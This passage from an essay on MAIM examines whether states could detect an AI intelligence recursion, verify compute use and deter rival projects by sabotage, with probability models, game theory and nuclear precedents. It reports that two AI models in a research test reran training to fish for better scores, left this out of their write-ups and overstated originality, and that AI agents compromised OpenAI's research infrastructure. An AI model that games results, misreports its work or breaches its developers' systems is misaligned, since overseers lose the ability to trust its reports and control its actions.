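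Intelligence agencies would have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, some spread over several sites, and several more in allied European countries. He thinks China has an easier task than the United States for now, because security at American companies is poor and an open society is easier to spy on. Chinese companies work closely with a government that can monitor its citizens with few restrictions. American analysts can study the models that Chinese companies publish, but those may not be the companies' best.

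Better spying would reduce the guesswork but could create new problems. A spy who knows enough to judge how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods, and the laboratory's government is unlikely to care which the spy intended. A state that fears sabotage also has good reason to spread false information understating its progress. During the Cold War the superpowers tacitly allowed each other some spying, but Arnold notes that botched missions sometimes nearly caused a dangerous escalation.

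Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same answer they give the RAND critics, that poor visibility is a danger of any race for superintelligence. That fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger. But it doesn't solve the problem for the selective threat, because a government that can't identify a recursion can't limit its attacks to one.

### How often an alarm would be right

Even when a warning system seems good, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that a rival is running a recursion when an intelligence agency checks, and that the agency detects 90% of real recursions but raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none.

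In 1,000 such checks, 20 would involve a recursion and the agency would catch 18 of them. The other 980 would involve ordinary work, and the agency would raise a false alarm about 49 of those. So only 18 of its 67 alarms would be right:

(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27%.

Inspections could greatly improve this figure by clearing innocent projects. The table shows what happens if inspections reduce false alarms or if a recursion becomes more likely.

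| Chance of a recursion | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 checks | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 67 | 27% |
| 2% | 1% | 28 | 65% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 23 | 79% |
| 20% | 5% | 220 | 82% |
| 20% | 20% | 340 | 53% |

The numbers in the last two rows may rise together. As AI improves, a recursion becomes more likely, which on its own makes an alarm more likely to be correct. But ordinary laboratories also hand more of their research to AI, which makes their work look more like a recursion and causes more false alarms.

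A 5% false-alarm rate is also a bigger problem if the agency has to watch a dozen laboratories. Even if none were running a recursion, each round of checks would have about a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent.

The agency could wait for a second, equally reliable check to confirm the alarm before recommending an attack. In the original example, this would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 27% to 87%, but the two checks together would catch only 81% of recursions. The improvement would be smaller if the same misleading evidence triggered both checks, which could easily happen.

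A government might attack even if an alarm has only a 27% chance of being real. Assuming the attack would work, it is the better choice if the government considers missing a real recursion more than 2.7 times as bad as attacking an innocent project. A government that expected a recursion to end in permanent domination would easily pass that threshold. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, the agency would wrongly accuse about 5 projects in 1,000 checks instead of 49, but each remaining alarm would be a much stronger reason to attack. Inspections would therefore protect ordinary AI work and also make the threat against a recursion more believable.

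### The dispute over red lines

All these calculations depend on a clear line between a recursion happening and not happening. Critics of MAIM doubt that the line is so clear, because a developer could approach it in small steps, a tactic known as salami slicing.

Delaney describes recursion as "quite fuzzy and continuous". The United States could add chips and lengthen its training runs a little at a time, without ever giving China an obvious moment to intervene. Abecassis similarly expects the speedup researchers get from AI to grow smoothly.

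Suppose AI does 80% of a laboratory's research and its share grows by 2 percentage points a month. If a foreign agency's estimate of that share could be off by 10 points either way, the agency could conclude up to five months too early or too late that the laboratory had crossed any given threshold. A five-month error might be tolerable if a recursion took years, but it would be most of the time available if the recursion took six months.

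Other red lines might be easier to test. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as critical capabilities, alongside fully autonomous AI research. Evaluators can test a model on hacking or virology, but an ordinary general-purpose model might pass either test, so a red line on those capabilities would restrict much more than recursion.

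Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line can be too vague and say "AGI" would not work as a threshold, but they consider recursion much clearer. They also defend imprecise lines by pointing out that laws often use words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly, and people still obey. Delaney offers a military example. Nobody has specified exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably send more jets if it knew that no country ever would.

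These are good arguments that an imprecise threat can restrain someone. But a Russian pilot can stay safe by keeping well away from NATO airspace, while a frontier AI company that kept well away from automated research would have to give up tools its competitors use every day. If the threat is vague, a cautious company also has to avoid some permitted work. Ambiguity might therefore help steady the pace of AI by slowing everyone down, but MAIM would lose the selectivity that distinguishes it from a broader restriction.

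Delaney agrees with Hendrycks and Khoja that early sabotage could reveal a red line, but the victim would have to know what had provoked the attack. An American company using AI for hundreds of research tasks might not know which one had alarmed Chinese officials unless they told the company.

### Whether a recursion would be visible

AI research is so far being automated task by task, which makes full automation harder to recognise than if it arrived all at once. Epoch AI, a research group, has divided the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents that write code, repair research systems and run experiments while people still set priorities and judge the results. Recursion in the strict sense would begin when people stopped setting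 priorities and judging results, and the datacentre might look no different after that change.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains some of the most detailed figures from inside a company. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an AI agent running) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked, so AI's share of the combined hours grew from under half to about three-quarters within a few months.

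OpenAI counted hours of effort, and an agent can run for eight hours without producing anything useful. Yet Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of "research output" for each day that humans worked. A foreign intelligence analyst could also mistake effort for output, since a specialist journalist did.

Other figures in the same document are better evidence of how close OpenAI is to a recursion. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the work researchers gave to agents. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research "intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. If interventions became rare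 and agents took over the planning, that would be a more useful warning than a rise in running time. OpenAI thinks governments should require companies to publicly track their progress towards such self-improvement, which would let rivals see these signs without stealing anything.

Independent tests suggest that AI could not yet run the whole research process in autumn 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new training technique. For comparison they used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that has a model learn from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen it. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. The models had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next.

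On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of the improvement from the human technique. It also slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for that. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Newer models still did not fully solve the task, although their training data probably included the human technique. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research but was improving exceptionally fast.

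This was a single research problem, and companies have stronger models that they have not released. Still, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar results from two case studies, in which agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

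The agents' own descriptions of their work could also mislead an intelligence agency. Owen and Bye found that when the two models struggled, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 privately described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model) but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both exaggerated how original their methods were. A spy who stole these write-ups might report that automated research had succeeded, and the company's managers could make the same mistake.

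METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has come close to the kind of inspection that a selective threat would need. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration.

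These results show that research can accelerate substantially while people are still involved. They also show how uncertain an inspection can be, since METR's estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. A rival could probably ignore the lower figure but might find the higher one alarming. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It would have even more reason to keep that evidence from inspectors working for a rival state.

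Outsiders who study only published models may miss the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could read Anthropic's public models as showing a single jump followed by the usual rate of progress, but not once the company's internal models are included. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is another name for an intelligence recursion.) Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

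Even companies' own thresholds for automated research are open to dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google lists both of its thresholds for research automation as "not reached" for Gemini 4 Argon. Companies define their thresholds differently, so a government could not simply compare their announcements.

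Employees' impressions may not settle the question either. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small staff survey with overly coarse questions. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI research would speed up greatly before AI fully automated it. If that happened, a red line at full automation might be crossed only after much of the shift in power it was meant to prevent.

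Experts who see the same evidence can still disagree about what will follow. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a workshop where specialists disagreed about how far automation could go because they started from different assumptions. American and Chinese analysts would probably disagree more.

Developers may not see everything that happens in their own projects. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

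### What verification tools can and can't detect

Verification is how one party checks that another keeps to declared limits. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several verification tools. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that new technical work gave an "early yet promising picture" of how states could use them. The tools differ a lot in how much they could show about a recursion.

**Chip location checks** measure how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other device can answer for it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because a congested network might have caused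 the delay.

Location checks can reveal that a chip has left its declared region, which makes them useful against smuggling. They miss disconnected chips and older chips without the feature. They may not distinguish between two datacentres in the same region, and they can't show what a chip is computing. They are probably the closest of these tools to routine use because they rely on familiar methods from networking and cryptography, but they are among the least informative about recursion.

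Inspectors could find out how many chips a datacentre has, how they are connected and how much power they use. Cameras could record changes between visits. Inspectors could also ask for computer logs and interview staff, much as METR did at Anthropic. But they could miss undeclared sites, and a company could change its work after they left.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a related problem that nuclear inspectors faced. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned Moscow's SS-20 missile but not its SS-25, which looked identical from outside. The two had different warhead configurations, which gave inspectors a physical difference to measure. AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour that experts everywhere would accept. Researchers are trying to work out what the individual parts of a model do, but their methods are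 not yet good enough to settle a dispute between governments.

Governments could start counting and photographing equipment fairly soon if they agreed to. Judging whether the computers were being used for forbidden research would be much harder, as METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 suggests.

Inspectors could learn more about a project's purpose by checking whether its chips are training or running models. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a company can answer customers' questions with much smaller groups of chips. Inspectors could look for this difference in network traffic, or manufacturers could make chips with separate modes for training and running models. Either method might reveal a large training run at a site whose operator claimed only to serve customers.

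Checking whether a datacentre is training models or running them is a poor way to detect a recursion. AI systems doing research are models being run, so a datacentre that did no training could house thousands of them. They would need training somewhere to produce their successors, but ordinary companies train new models too. Reinforcement learning combines both activities, because a model is run on many attempts at a task and then trained on the results. These checks are still at the research stage, and nobody has shown that they would work against a developer trying to disguise its activity.

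A datacentre can also switch quickly from one kind of work to another. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models grew by 17%, which offset about 85% of the decline, so total activity barely changed. An inspector who measured only electricity or overall chip use would have seen almost no sign of this shift.

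At jointly monitored facilities, representatives of rival states would watch continuously. They could compare each large job with what the owner had declared, and notice if chips moved from customer service to research. MIRI's proposed agreement relies on this kind of monitoring. The monitors would still miss a secret cluster elsewhere, and they could not stop researchers from improving algorithms on smaller computers.

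Most of what such a facility needs already exists, including guards, cameras and records of which jobs run on which chips. But the monitors would have to learn enough about each job to recognise a recursion without learning how to copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using an AI inspector for this, but Arnold objects that it does not exist yet and might not until after the dangerous research has begun. The two governments would also have to agree to let each other in, and so far they have agreed only to talk and to warn each other about serious incidents.

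All four tools are much better at finding and counting chips than at recognising a recursion. A government that wanted a reliable red line soon would therefore probably have to draw it around large training runs or concentrations of chips, much as Abecassis recommends. That line would mostly catch the ordinary AI development that Hendrycks and colleagues want to leave alone.

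## Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

Even if rivals could recognise a dangerous AI project in time, their threat to sabotage it would still have to change the plans of the government behind it. Rehman and colleagues doubt that it would, because a state loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers a successful attack. Since the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

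The argument works if giving up the project leaves a state with nothing. But Hendrycks and colleagues would let a state keep its ordinary AI industry if it gave up an unsupervised intelligence recursion, and that industry could be worth a great deal.

### What a state keeps by holding back

A simple model with invented numbers shows why this matters. Let *q* be the chance that rivals disable a bid for dominance, *W* the gain if the bid succeeds, *C* the added penalty if it fails, and *R* the value of restrained development. The bid is worth (1 − *q*) × *W* − *q* × *C* on average. A government that cares only about averages will hold back if *R* is larger, which happens when

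*q* > (*W* − *R*) / (*W* + *C*).

| Situation | *W* | *R* | *C* | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint is worth nothing | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Restraint is valuable | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60% |
| Failure also brings a penalty | 100 | 40 | 50 | 40% |
| Restraint is more valuable still | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30% |
| Dominance is worth ten times as much | 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 96% |

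Rehman and colleagues' argument fits the top row, where sabotage would deter only if it were certain to happen. If restrained development is worth 40% as much as dominance, a 60% chance of sabotage is enough to deter. A penalty for failure, such as sanctions or the loss of expensive datacentres, lowers the required chance to 40%.

The threat therefore works partly because states are allowed to keep developing AI. If a state tried to deny its rival all the benefits of AI, it would have to be almost certain of succeeding. A less reliable threat could deter a recursion if the rival remained free to automate factories and develop medicines. This is a good reason to prefer stabilising AI progress to halting it. MIRI's proposed halt would also leave countries something of value, because they could keep using existing models, but *R* would probably be lower than under MAIM.

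The bottom row quantifies Abecassis's worry that a government expecting permanent dominance would be hard to deter. Its rivals would also have more reason to attack, so *q* might rise too. If the government would gain less, as James Fearon's argument about nuclear forces suggests, deterrence is easier but also less necessary.

Mild sabotage deters less than the table suggests. If an attack corrupts one training run and leaves the rest of the country's AI industry alone, the government still has development worth 40, as if it had never made the bid. *C* is then −40, and the threshold goes back to 100%. Sabotage can deter a bid only if failure leaves the state worse off than holding back would have. Hendrycks and colleagues want sabotage to stay limited so that it doesn't start a war, but the more limited it is, the closer Rehman and colleagues are to being right.

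The state may also be able to try again. If it can make two attempts, rivals need about a 77% chance of stopping each one to have a 60% chance of stopping both. With three attempts they need about 84%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that trying again takes no money or time. In practice each attempt takes both, and a rival might catch up in the meantime.

Preparing for sabotage is also expensive, which Hendrycks and Khoja count in MAIM's favour. In the model, spending 10 on protection lowers the threshold for deterrence from 60% to 50%, because the state pays whether or not its bid succeeds. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to work. If it cut the chance of successful sabotage from 65% to 45%, a state that had been holding back would now go ahead, because 45% is below the new threshold.

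Fear of a secret rival project makes deterrence harder. Suppose restraint is worth 40 if the rival also holds back, but −60 if the rival secretly builds a superintelligence first. With a 20% chance of a successful secret project, *R* falls from 40 to 20:

0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × (−60) = 20.

The threshold would then rise from 60% to about 71%. It would rise to 80% if a state whose own bid failed did not face the same danger from its rival. Inspections that ruled out a secret project would restore the value of restraint, so they would help to deter a bid even if they did not affect anyone's ability to sabotage it.

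All this assumes that a government weighs its options calmly, but leaders who expect national ruin may take the risk at worse odds. They may also be unable to estimate *q*, because a rival that reveals how it would get into a datacentre lets the owner fix the weakness.

### Whether a rival would carry out the threat

A state considering sabotage can use the earlier test for attacking a hardened datacentre, weighing the expected benefit of stopping the project against the expected harm from the attack, which here is mainly the risk of war. Suppose the state values stopping the project at 100 and avoiding a war at 1,000. A covert cyberattack with a 30% chance of disabling the project and a 2% chance of starting a war has an expected benefit of 30 and an expected harm of 20, so the state goes ahead. A missile strike with an 80% chance of disabling the project and a 30% chance of starting a war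 has an expected benefit of 80 and an expected harm of 300, so the state does not launch it.

In this example, a leading state that would hold back only if it faced a 60% chance of sabotage could ignore both the weak attack and the strong one, because the only believable attack is too weak to deter it.

A series of covert attacks could close the gap. Three independent attempts would have about a 66% chance of disabling the project, with at most a 6% chance of war. That is just enough to deter the leader, and the attacker's expected gain of 66 would still exceed its expected loss of 59. So MAIM probably has the best chance of working through a sustained campaign at the lower end of the escalation ladder, if the recursion is slow enough to allow one. But real attempts would not be independent, because the victim would learn from each one.

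In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers the same problem from the side of a country trying to prevent attacks on its AI industry. He thinks American nuclear and conventional forces may do much to discourage a large attack, since crippling such an extensive industry would take more than a few low-casualty strikes. But he is certain that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' preference for covert sabotage, at least as a threat that a rival might carry out.

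Mueller adds that a country can make its threat to retaliate more believable by putting its valuable facilities near civilians, so that an attack is more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend building datacentres in remote places, where rivals could attack them with few deaths. But a government planning a recursion would have a reason to build in or near cities, which would make sabotage by missile less likely but much more dangerous.

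Mueller also distinguishes preemption from prevention. A state attacks preemptively to strike before an enemy that is about to attack, and preventively because waiting looks worse than acting now. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM preemption, but by Mueller's definition an attack on a research project would usually be preventive. The difference matters because preemptive war may be legal and preventive war usually isn't. A state that sabotaged a recursion would probably have to justify the attack to its allies as well as to the victim, unless governments already regarded a recursion as an act of aggression.

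Some American analysts already discuss such attacks openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers what the United States should do if China made a surprise breakthrough. Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wants the government to study diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options, including strikes on Chinese datacentres before China achieves AGI. Officials would have to decide which facilities to hit and weigh the risk of a general war. At an online event the following week, he urged the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify acting.

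William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking datacentres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness". Stokes's proposal is not government policy, and studying an attack is a much smaller step than ordering one. But the proposal is some evidence for Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that security experts will come to see sabotage as a serious option. It also shows that these experts might consider sabotage against AGI projects in general, a much broader target than a recursion.

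Whether leaders would act depends heavily on what they believe AI can do. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine what might tempt a state to go to war to gain the advantages of AGI or deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI summarises their answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". This creates a dilemma for MAIM's promoters, because the belief that makes their threat credible also makes war more likely.

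Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which people playing governments sometimes use military force when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. Disruptions to the chip supply in these games slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the world less stable. Players risk nothing by starting a war, so the games probably exaggerate how readily real governments would start one. The games also offer some evidence about the leaders in the race, who kept going often enough that others felt they had to attack.

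### What game theory adds

A government's best choice also depends on what it expects its rival to choose. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled this for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two identical countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that puts less effort into managing risk. Neither knows what the other will choose, and exactly one of them develops AGI.

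The winner receives *A* and the other country receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. Acceleration by either country imposes a loss *c* on both, representing dangers such as an uncontrolled AI, new weapons in the wrong hands or a great-power war.

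Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 40, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10. One country's average payoffs are then:

| Its own strategy | Rival uses baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 48 |
| Accelerated | 72 | 60 |

Whatever the rival does, accelerating pays slightly better. Both countries therefore accelerate and get 60, although both would have got 70 by being careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has a reason to make a choice that leaves them both worse off. Abraham and colleagues show that it arises whenever

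(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains, on average, by accelerating when its rival does not. In the example it is 12, which is more than the cost of 10.

If the shared harm rises to 20, accelerating alone is worth only 62, so a country that expects its rival to be careful should be careful too. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it should do the same, because it will suffer the shared harm anyway and would rather not lose the race as well. Economists call this a coordination game. Either both countries are careful or both race, and neither can do better by changing course alone. Agreeing on the danger makes cooperation possible, but each country still needs assurance that the other will be careful.

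Abraham and colleagues leave sabotage out of the model, but it is easy to add. In the original example, a country gains only 2 by accelerating alone. If the threat of sabotage or any other punishment reduced its expected payoff from accelerating by more than 2, careful development by both sides would become stable. Even a quite unreliable threat could be enough. If the winner's prize were 1,000 instead of 100, however, the expected punishment would have to exceed 182.

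The prisoner's dilemma also depends on the value of second place. If the loser could copy or steal most of the benefits, so that *B* were 90, accelerating alone would gain a state only 2 before subtracting the shared cost of 10, and the dilemma would disappear. This favours MAIM's tolerance of espionage between superpowers, and it fits the possibility that China would be content to follow the United States closely.

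In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until one of them develops AGI. They also earn something in the meantime from less advanced AI. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and *G* the amount by which a country earns more in that round if both are careful than if it accelerates alone. If each country has to stick to one strategy, careful development by both is stable when

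((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *G*.

With the numbers above, the part in square brackets is 2. *G* therefore has to be greater than about 0.22 if there is a 90% chance that AGI will not arrive in a round, and greater than 2 if the chance is 50%. So cooperation is easier while AGI seems far away and ordinary AI is profitable. As AGI gets closer, the income from ordinary AI matters less and the temptation to break away grows, which would make restraint most fragile when MAIM most depends on it.

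The condition also requires that careful development earn more in the meantime than breaking away. This could be true if haste caused accidents or a public backlash, but a company that releases better models sooner usually makes more money. If *G* were negative, careful development would be stable only if the shared danger outweighed the advantage of winning.

Countries that can react to each other could instead both be careful until one accelerated, after which both would accelerate permanently. Abraham and colleagues find that this threat can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries do better by being careful together than by racing. Punishing a defector this way carries less risk of immediate war than attacking it. But the punishment would probably come too late if recursive self-improvement gave the defector a long lead, and it only works if the other side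 can detect the defection.

In the model, both countries agree about the benefits and dangers, which is a major simplification. American and Chinese leaders may well disagree, and one side's careful development could look like acceleration to the other.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, does include sabotage. It also starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do it. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the relationship less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals.

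Root's result fits the prediction that great powers will sabotage each other's AI projects better than the hope that they will hold back. Deterrence succeeds when nobody has to carry out the threat. In Root's basic game, both countries sabotage each other and lose some of the growth that cooperation would have brought. That would slow AI progress, but it would also bring constant hostility and damage ordinary projects as well as dangerous ones.

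### Punishing a bid that succeeds

Sabotage can only punish a state before it has a superintelligence. A state that finished its project might be beyond anyone's reach, which is why *W* is so large. *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) suggests reducing *W* instead.

Manheim proposes a public agreement that anyone who breaks the rules on building superintelligence should lose more than they gain. Unusually, the superintelligence itself would enforce the agreement. Manheim expects a superintelligence with roughly human values to understand treachery and to know from its training data that people had widely condemned it. The superintelligence might then refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it, or might punish them. Anyone thinking of cheating would have to worry about this.

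In the earlier example, a 30% chance that the superintelligence would withhold every benefit from its creators would reduce *W* from 100 to 70. The chance of sabotage needed to deter them would fall from 60% to about 43%. If they put the chance of gaining nothing at 60%, *W* would be 40 and they would have no reason to make the bid, even without the threat of sabotage.

But a government willing to break a treaty would also try to build an AI that obeyed the government and ignored the treaty. Manheim accepts this is possible, but says it would be disastrous for the creators too, because they couldn't trust such a system. A government confident in its engineers would disagree. The proposal also relies on a superintelligence judging and punishing human governments, which many people would consider a loss of control in itself.

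Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally", which seems right. States could adopt it alongside other measures because it requires no inspectors and does not start wars. Companies and governments would still have to agree on the rules it is meant to enforce.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have considered or carried out attacks on rivals' nuclear programmes for more than sixty years. The results are useful evidence of what happens after an attack, although nuclear programmes differ from AI projects in several ways.

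| Case | Estimated delay | What the target did |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1960–64: the United States considered an attack | None | Tested a bomb |
| Iraq, 1981: Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Disputed | Started a larger, secret programme |
| Iran, around 2009–10: the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges | Between almost nothing and two years | Replaced them and added thousands more |
| Iran, June 2025: Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Between a few months and two years | Restricted international inspectors |

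The Chinese case is the closest to MAIM in that American leaders feared a large rival's programme and had time to stop it. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered air strikes, sabotage and joint action with the Soviet Union. In July 1963, Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised China's programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in acting against it. According to a State Department planning paper of April 1964, an attack would put the Chinese facilities out of operation for perhaps four or five years at best, and a small Chinese arsenal would not justify the political damage and military risk.

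Johnson's senior advisers agreed in September 1964 that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. Even with satellite photographs of the test site, American intelligence had judged in late August that a test was unlikely before the end of the year, and analysts expected the bomb to use plutonium. China tested a bomb on 16 October that used enriched uranium.

This is evidence that a powerful state may tolerate a development it fears. At the time, China had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so attacking it was less dangerous than attacking an American or Chinese datacentre would be now. MAIM's supporters can reply that China was still far weaker than the United States after its first bomb, whereas a recursion might leave the United States at China's mercy. American leaders might have decided differently if they had expected the bomb to do that.

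On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-supplied Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. Using new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Saddam Hussein's government gave the new programme far more staff and money, and by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon. Iraq lost the Gulf War that year, and international inspectors then found and dismantled the programme.

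The sabotage made the Iraqi government value the bomb more highly. In the simple model, the attack raised *W* while making one attempt fail. The government also hid its work in response, so a second attack would have been much harder.

Stuxnet, which struck Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, resembles the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer. It destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges without killing anyone or starting a war. American officials estimated that the wider sabotage effort had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but other experts noted that Iran's production of enriched uranium soon recovered. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as in 2010.

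Iran accepted strict limits in 2015, when it agreed to remove most of its centrifuges and admit inspectors in return for relief from economic sanctions. The possibility of an attack may have helped, but the agreement also made restraint more valuable, which is consistent with the simple model. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored the sanctions, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. In April 2021, two days after an explosion at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israeli sabotage, the Iranian government announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, much closer to weapons grade than before.

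Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. According to an early American intelligence assessment, the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The strikes also left outsiders knowing less about the programme, because Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer confirm the whereabouts of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

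If there was a delay, it did not end the confrontation. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*.

These cases suggest that sabotage is better at delaying a determined government than at changing its mind. But the sample is biased, because a government that gave up its plans for fear of an attack would leave little trace. At least one attack also appears to have worked. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it before civil war broke out in 2011.

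A delay could matter more in AI than in nuclear technology. Two years made little difference to whether Iran could eventually enrich uranium, but a frontier AI developer that lost two years would fall several generations of models behind. Hendrycks and Khoja only hope to gain "some years", which would be ambitious but not absurd judging by the nuclear record. An AI project that needs a vast datacentre would be harder to hide, although the model is only a file, and its owner can keep copies in many places.

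### When Iran attacked datacentres

Iran retaliated for the attacks of February 2026 by firing drones and missiles at several Gulf states. On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacentres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies datacentre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (a giant company that rents out computing).

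The strikes cut off power, and Bisnow reports that water from fire-fighting systems caused further damage. Two of the three separate groups of datacentres in AWS's Emirati region went offline. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments. Free Press Journal's *Iran hits Amazon Web Services building in Bahrain* reports that more than 100 AWS services were disrupted and describes another strike in Bahrain later that month.

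Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the AWS datacentres for supporting American military and intelligence networks. The American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, but did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. Iran was trying to hurt an enemy during a war, not to stop anyone from building a more advanced AI, so the attacks are poor evidence about whether threats of sabotage deter.

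The Iranian strikes are better evidence about how long physical damage can last. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September, more than six months later, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati groups, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Iran, a much weaker country than China, had put expensive facilities out of action for at least half a year. Destroying a datacentre could clearly do the kind of lasting damage that mild cyber sabotage would not.

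The attacks did less damage to Amazon as a whole. AWS urged customers to move their work to other regions, and Amazon was planning to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. A frontier developer could likewise move its most important research to other sites and give up some of its commercial work.

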